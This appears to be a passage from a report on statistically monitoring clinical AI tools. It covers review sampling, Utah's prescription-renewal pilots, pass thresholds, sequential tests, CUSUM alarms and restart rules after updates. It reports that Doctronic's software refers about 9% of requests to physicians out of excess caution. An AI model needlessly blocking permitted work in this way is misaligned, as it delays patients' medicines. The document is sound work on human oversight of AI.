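| Random notes | 400 | 650 | 900 |
| Second readings | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Severe errors found a month, at 80% sensitivity | 6.6 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Bound after a clean month | 0.75% | 0.46% | 0.33% |
| Bound after a clean quarter | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
| The same, at 80% sensitivity | 0.31% | 0.19% | 0.14% |

Using only the three best triggers results in 1.4 fewer corrected notes a month but lowers the bound by more than a third. That looks like the better trade-off, but the counts come from a single month. The group could start with the balanced plan and, if the counts stay similar over a quarter or two, move hours from the weaker triggers to random notes.

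The random-only plan has the lowest calculated bound, but that bound assumes 80% sensitivity, and the plan leaves no time to check that figure. Its reviewers would see a severe error in only one note in 1,000, and people miss the largest share of errors when errors are rare. Without a check, the hospital would not know if reviewers recognised only half of the errors, which would raise the bound after a clean quarter from 0.14% to 0.22%.

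## Moving from full review to sampling, and deciding what to do with results

The hospital group's monthly plan is for software already in routine use. A new tool has no track record, so an organisation may have experts check every output at first and move to a sample once the results are good enough. It has to decide beforehand what counts as good enough and what would make it return to fuller review. Utah has published rules of this kind for several companies that use AI to renew prescriptions.

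### Utah's phased release of prescription renewals

Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the old prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It either recommends renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

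The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of some licensing rules for a year and sets out three phases of review. A second company, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs under a similar agreement, which the office has summarised. The state also runs "care pathway" pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few simple conditions, including mild acne. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the rules for these pilots.

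| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Weekly |
| Long-term sample | 5–10% of renewals a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark | None in numbers | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

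A hard stop is a rule that forces the software to hand the case to a person. The triggers for Legion's hard stops include signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

Doctronic's review protocol lists benchmarks but no pass marks. The benchmarks include the share of requests that the AI approves, its agreement with physicians, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, customer satisfaction and speed. None of them counts severe errors, although the company must separately report complaints and any adverse health outcomes it learns of.

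In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would review 250 decisions in each drug class, but the agreement required 250 patients in total. The state has since changed the rule to keep each medication group in phase one until it reaches 250 prescriptions. This is an improvement because the original list covers at least nine drug classes, and 250 patients drawn from all of them might have included only a few who took blood thinners.

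HLTH (2026) and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* both describe the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. If physicians reviewed only 100 of those 1,000 and found no severe errors, the upper bound on the severe-error rate would be about 3%, instead of 0.3% with all 1,000 reviewed.

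Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership. Doctronic's agreement ran until October 2026, and the state has to approve any extension. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic among the pilots, alongside Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### Testing the agreement thresholds

Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests, so it passes with four or fewer disagreements, since five would give exactly 98%. In the next 1,000 requests, it passes with nine or fewer.

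These limits apply to the sample, and the true rate can be higher. The exact 95% upper bound on the true disagreement rate is about 3.6% with four disagreements in 250 requests, and about 1.6% with nine in 1,000. The next table shows each stage's chance of passing at different true rates (its operating characteristic), assuming the requests are independent.

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first stage | Passes the second stage | Passes both |
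|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 1.5% | 68% | 7% | 5% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The first stage is a weak test, because software with a true disagreement rate of 2% passes it 44% of the time. The second stage would almost certainly stop that software, but by then up to 1,000 prescriptions would have gone out without a physician checking them first. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, the first stage could allow only one disagreement in 250. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the second stage could allow only four in 1,000.

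Repeat customers weaken the evidence a little further, because renewals for one patient share the same medical history. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return for second and third prescriptions. The state now counts prescriptions, so 250 of them may come from far fewer than 250 patients.

### Disagreements and severe errors

In May, Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

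For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 thought it overly cautious |

Overall agreement was therefore about 85%. More than half of the disagreements were over needless referrals, which may delay a patient's medicine but do not give anyone the wrong drug. A single agreement rate gives a needless referral the same weight as a dangerous renewal.

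The 65 disputed renewals may not have been severe errors. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians were still approving every prescription, so the absence of incidents reflects their review as well as the software. Doctronic rated its own cases, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

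Agreement can also hide a severe error. Physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new heart problem, the reviewer would see nothing wrong in the record and agree. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, wrote to Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and that an evaluation should also check whether the system misses clinically significant problems.

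A phased release should therefore set a separate limit for severe errors. Legion could pass its second stage with nine disagreements even if all nine were dangerous, which would be nine times the rate in the hospital group's notes. The care pathway pilots come closer to this because they allow no missed hard stops, but a missed hard stop is only one kind of severe error.

The hospital group has no agreement rate to use, because a note is not a yes-or-no decision. Instead, it could have experts read the first 250 notes before doctors sign them, which takes 25 hours, and continue only if they find no severe errors. Software with a severe-error rate of 1% would pass this test 8% of the time, and software with a rate of 0.1% would pass 78% of the time. The test can therefore stop very bad software early, but it cannot show that severe errors are as rare as one in 1,000.

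### A second review given only to disagreements

The data sheet also contains a higher figure than 91%. When the first physician asked for more information about a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. This figure could not have come out below 91%. If the first physician agrees with a share a of renewals, and the second accepts a share b of the rest, the combined figure is

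a + (1 − a) × b

The second term is never negative. Here a is 0.91 and the total is 0.97, so b, the share of questioned renewals that the second physician accepted, is about two-thirds. Nobody checked whether a second physician would have questioned any of the 91 renewals that the first had accepted.

That number can be roughly estimated if neither physician is stricter than the other. The second physician would then question about as many of the first's approvals as the first would of the second's, or six in every 100 renewals.

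| Out of 100 recommended renewals | Number |
|---|---|
| Both physicians approve | 85 |
| One approves and the other asks for more information | 12 |
| Both ask for more information | 3 |

The same opinions therefore give an agreement rate of 97% if one approval is enough, 91% for a single physician and 85% if both must approve. Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between the first and second reviews to expected disagreement between reviewers, which probably explains part of it. The estimate also fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, which report that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. In the table, two physicians agree with each other on 88 of 100 renewals, and a single physician agrees with the AI on 91.

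That is less reassuring than it sounds, because each physician questions nine renewals but they have only three in common, so the result depends heavily on who reads the case. This disagreement also makes a high pass mark hard to interpret. If two physicians agree on only 88% of cases, software that copied one of them perfectly would match the other on only 88% and fail Legion's first stage. Legion's shorter list of drugs may produce more consistent judgments.

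A fair second review would cover all the disagreements and a random sample of the approvals, and would hide the first verdict from the second physician. There are 91 approvals for every nine disagreements, so checking even a tenth of the approvals would double the number of second reviews. However, checking approvals is the only way the second review could find an error the first physician missed.

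### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also objected to treating renewals as routine, arguing that each one requires a new review of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, it said, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

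The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a physician still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also criticised the board for issuing its letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its May meeting and voted to hold a joint session with the AI office, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

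The state's reply is convincing for phase one but covers the later phases in less detail. In phase three, physicians would not see 90–95% of the renewals the AI issues. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that human review then becomes episodic instead of continuous. The promise to cancel the pilot if it misses its benchmarks is also hard to test, because the review protocol doesn't quantify them.

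The board's concern about reassessment is harder to answer with agreement rates. At the May meeting, its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that the AI depends on what patients tell it, and patients leave things out. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, and the state later told the board that it had improved its requirements on records. A direct test would be to have a physician interview a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's summaries, then compare the physician's histories with the AI's.

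### Pooling months and repeated tests

Once a tool reaches the sampling phase, reviewers see few severe errors in any one month. If Doctronic issued 1,000 renewals a month, a 5–10% sample would be 50 to 100 reviews, and a month with no severe errors in the sample would leave an upper bound of roughly 3–6% on the severe error rate. The agreement has no rule for combining results across months.

Pooling samples from several months lowers the upper bound on the severe error rate, as long as the software, the definition of a severe error and the selection method stay the same. But pooling also makes it take longer to notice a change. If an update doubles the error rate at the start of March, two-thirds of the outputs in a January to March sample still come from the old software.

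Testing every month has the opposite problem. Under the balanced plan, reviewers who recognise 80% of severe errors find an average of 0.32 a month in the random notes when the true rate is 0.1%. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm whenever they find two or more in a month. The chance of a false alarm is 4% in any one month, but about 40% over a year. If the true rate doubles, the chance of an alarm is 14% a month, so the hospital would wait more than seven months on average for an alarm.

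### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the hospital look at the results after every review without losing control of the error rates. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War. The hospital chooses an acceptable rate p₀ and an unacceptable rate p₁. After n reviews with k severe errors, it calculates how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

(p₁/p₀)^k × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]^(n − k)

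To keep both kinds of mistake at about 5%, the test rejects the software when this ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Reviewers continue while the ratio is between those limits.

Suppose the hospital is deciding whether to release a new version, with p₀ at 0.1% and p₁ at 1%. Each severe error multiplies the ratio by 10, and each clean note multiplies it by 0.991. The version passes after 326 reviews with no severe errors, or after 581 with one. It fails if two severe errors turn up within the first 185 notes.

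A fixed-size plan would need 628 reviews, with two errors allowed, to give at least the same protection. When the true error rate is 0.1%, the sequential test ends after 326 reviews in 72% of cases, which saves about 30 hours. Its main inconvenience is that nobody knows in advance how many reviewers to book.

### A worked alarm rule

Wald's test suits a single decision, such as whether to release a version. For continuous monitoring, a more useful tool is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The chart adds up small excesses from week to week, so several slightly bad weeks can raise an alarm even if none would alone.

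Severe errors are too rare for a fast chart, so suppose the hospital also counts moderate errors, which somebody has to correct but which would not cause serious harm. Reviewers find them in 2% of random notes, or two a week in a weekly sample of 100. The hospital wants to know if that doubles to four. It keeps a running score S and updates it each week:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + errors this week − 3)

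The 3 lies between the normal count of 2 and the doubled count of 4. The usual formula gives (4 − 2)/ln(4/2), or about 2.9, which rounds to 3. In a normal week the score falls or stays at zero, and after a doubling it tends to rise by one a week. The hospital investigates when the score reaches 5.

In this example, an update arrives after the fourth week.

| Week | Moderate errors in 100 notes | Score |
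|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 5: alarm |

If the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the rule gives a false alarm about once every 190 weeks, or three and a half years. It detects a doubling after about five weeks on average. A simpler rule that is triggered by a single week with seven errors has a similar false-alarm rate, about one every 220 weeks, but takes nine weeks to detect the same change.

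The rule works only to the extent that moderate errors rise along with severe ones. An update could improve the wording of most notes but start omitting allergies from a few. The hospital therefore cannot treat a chart that shows no rise in errors as evidence about severe errors, and it must still respond to each severe error that reviewers find.

### Confidence sequences

An alarm rule does not give an upper bound, and the usual 95% bound is valid only if the hospital calculates it once, from a sample whose size was set in advance. If the hospital recalculates the bound every month and publishes the lowest one, the chance that it is too low exceeds 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds with a 95% chance that all of them hold, no matter how often the hospital recalculates or when it stops.

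One standard construction compares two probabilities of the results so far. The first is an average over every possible error rate from 0 to 1, and the second assumes a particular rate p. If p is the true rate, the ratio of the first to the second has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For n clean reviews, the average is 1/(n + 1) and the second probability is (1 − p)^n, so the bound is the value of p that solves

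(1 − p)^n = 0.05/(n + 1)

If the hospital knows it will look at the results exactly 12 times in a year, it can instead divide the 5% by 12 and use an ordinary bound at that stricter level each month.

| Clean random reviews | One planned look | Twelve planned looks | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (one month) | 0.75% | 1.36% | 2.2% |
| 1,200 (one quarter) | 0.25% | 0.46% | 0.84% |
| 4,800 (one year) | 0.06% | 0.11% | 0.24% |

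Allowing unlimited looks raises the bound substantially. A hospital with a monthly meeting would do better with 12 planned looks, and it could get the lowest bound by publishing only once a year. It could still run the CUSUM chart every week, provided that an alarm leads to an investigation and not to an unplanned bound.

### When a change restarts the count

Reviews of an old version cannot bound the error rate of a new one. The count should restart after any change that could alter what the software writes or decides, including a new model, a new prompt, a different source of patient data, or a new group of patients or drugs. A change to the colour of a button does not require a restart. If the vendor says only that it has made "improvements", the hospital should restart the count.

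Under Doctronic's agreement, guidelines and safety settings are expected to be updated regularly, and clinical outcomes will feed back into the AI's training. The review protocol does not say that any of these changes would return the software to an earlier phase. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor whose commentary TechTarget describes, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received.

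Doctronic's software currently refers about 9% of all requests to a physician out of what is judged to be too much caution. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of them. The software would then renew many of these requests itself, and probably some that physicians had thought it was right to refer. The 91% agreement rate does not cover those cases, because it describes only requests that the software would already have renewed. The state has said that it is in no hurry to see the software become less cautious. If it does allow the change, the affected requests should go back to review before issue.

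If the vendor changed its model every month, restarting the sample each time would limit the hospital group to at most 400 random reviews of each version, and the bound would stay at 0.75% or higher. The group can ask for fewer, larger updates with advance notice. It can also run the new version on saved transcripts and have experts read the notes in which the two versions differ on a drug, a dose, an allergy or a warning sign. This comparison can reveal new errors quickly, but it does not replace a fresh random sample.

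A team must change the software before restarting a review, and must not restart just because the result was bad. Suppose a hospital needs 2,995 reviews in a row without an error to rule out an error rate of 0.1%, and starts again whenever a review finds one. Software with exactly that error rate has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of 10. The hospital should publish every attempt and what it changed between them.

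### What one severe error should set off

The hospital group's software makes about 20 severe errors a month, and reviewers expect to find six or seven of them, mostly among the flagged notes. If every severe error led to suspension, the software would never run. Even if the software did not change, reviewers would find at least one severe error among the random notes in 27% of months. The response should therefore depend on what caused the error and whether it is likely to recur.

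| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One severe error, from any source | Correct the record, tell the care team, save the recording, look for the cause and search for similar notes |
| A second case with the same cause | Read every note that shares the cause and switch off the template or feature |
| Two severe errors in one month's random notes, or a CUSUM alarm | Review 1,000 fresh random notes |
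| Three or more severe errors in those 1,000 notes | Suspend the software |
| Serious harm to a patient, or a dangerous fault that the hospital cannot isolate | Suspend the software at once |

The first row applies even if the error was found through a complaint and does not count toward any rate. The correction comes before the search for a cause because the search can take days, and a patient may take the wrong dose that evening.

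The wider review needs new notes because the hospital chose to investigate after seeing an unusually bad sample, and including that sample would make the error rate look too high. If reviewers catch 80% of severe errors, they would find three or more in 1,000 new notes only 5% of the time at the usual rate of 0.1%, but 62% of the time if the rate had quadrupled and 99% of the time if it had reached 1%. The review would use the whole month's 100 hours, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which other work to postpone.

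Utah's care pathway pilots have a stricter rule. A company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's independent decisions and returns the pilot to physician review of every case. Once a pilot has moved to monthly sampling, the company must also immediately review every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets the state demand a plan if the company fails to meet its obligations, and end the pilot if the plan is inadequate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can also end any agreement at any time, according to its page *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. Doctronic's review protocol does not specify which findings would lead the state to do so.

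Returning to full review is practical for a small pilot whose company employs physicians to do it. For the hospital group, it would take 2,000 reviewer hours a month, 20 times what the group has. The group's realistic options are to switch the software off and have doctors write their own notes again, or to limit it to about 1,000 notes a month so that experts can read them all. The group should test switching the software off before it needs to. If clinics have cut typing support or lengthened appointment lists because of the software, managers will find it hard to suspend it even when the rule requires them to.

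Software repaired after a suspension is a new version, so it should go through the sequential test again before it returns to routine use, beginning with notes of the kind that failed.
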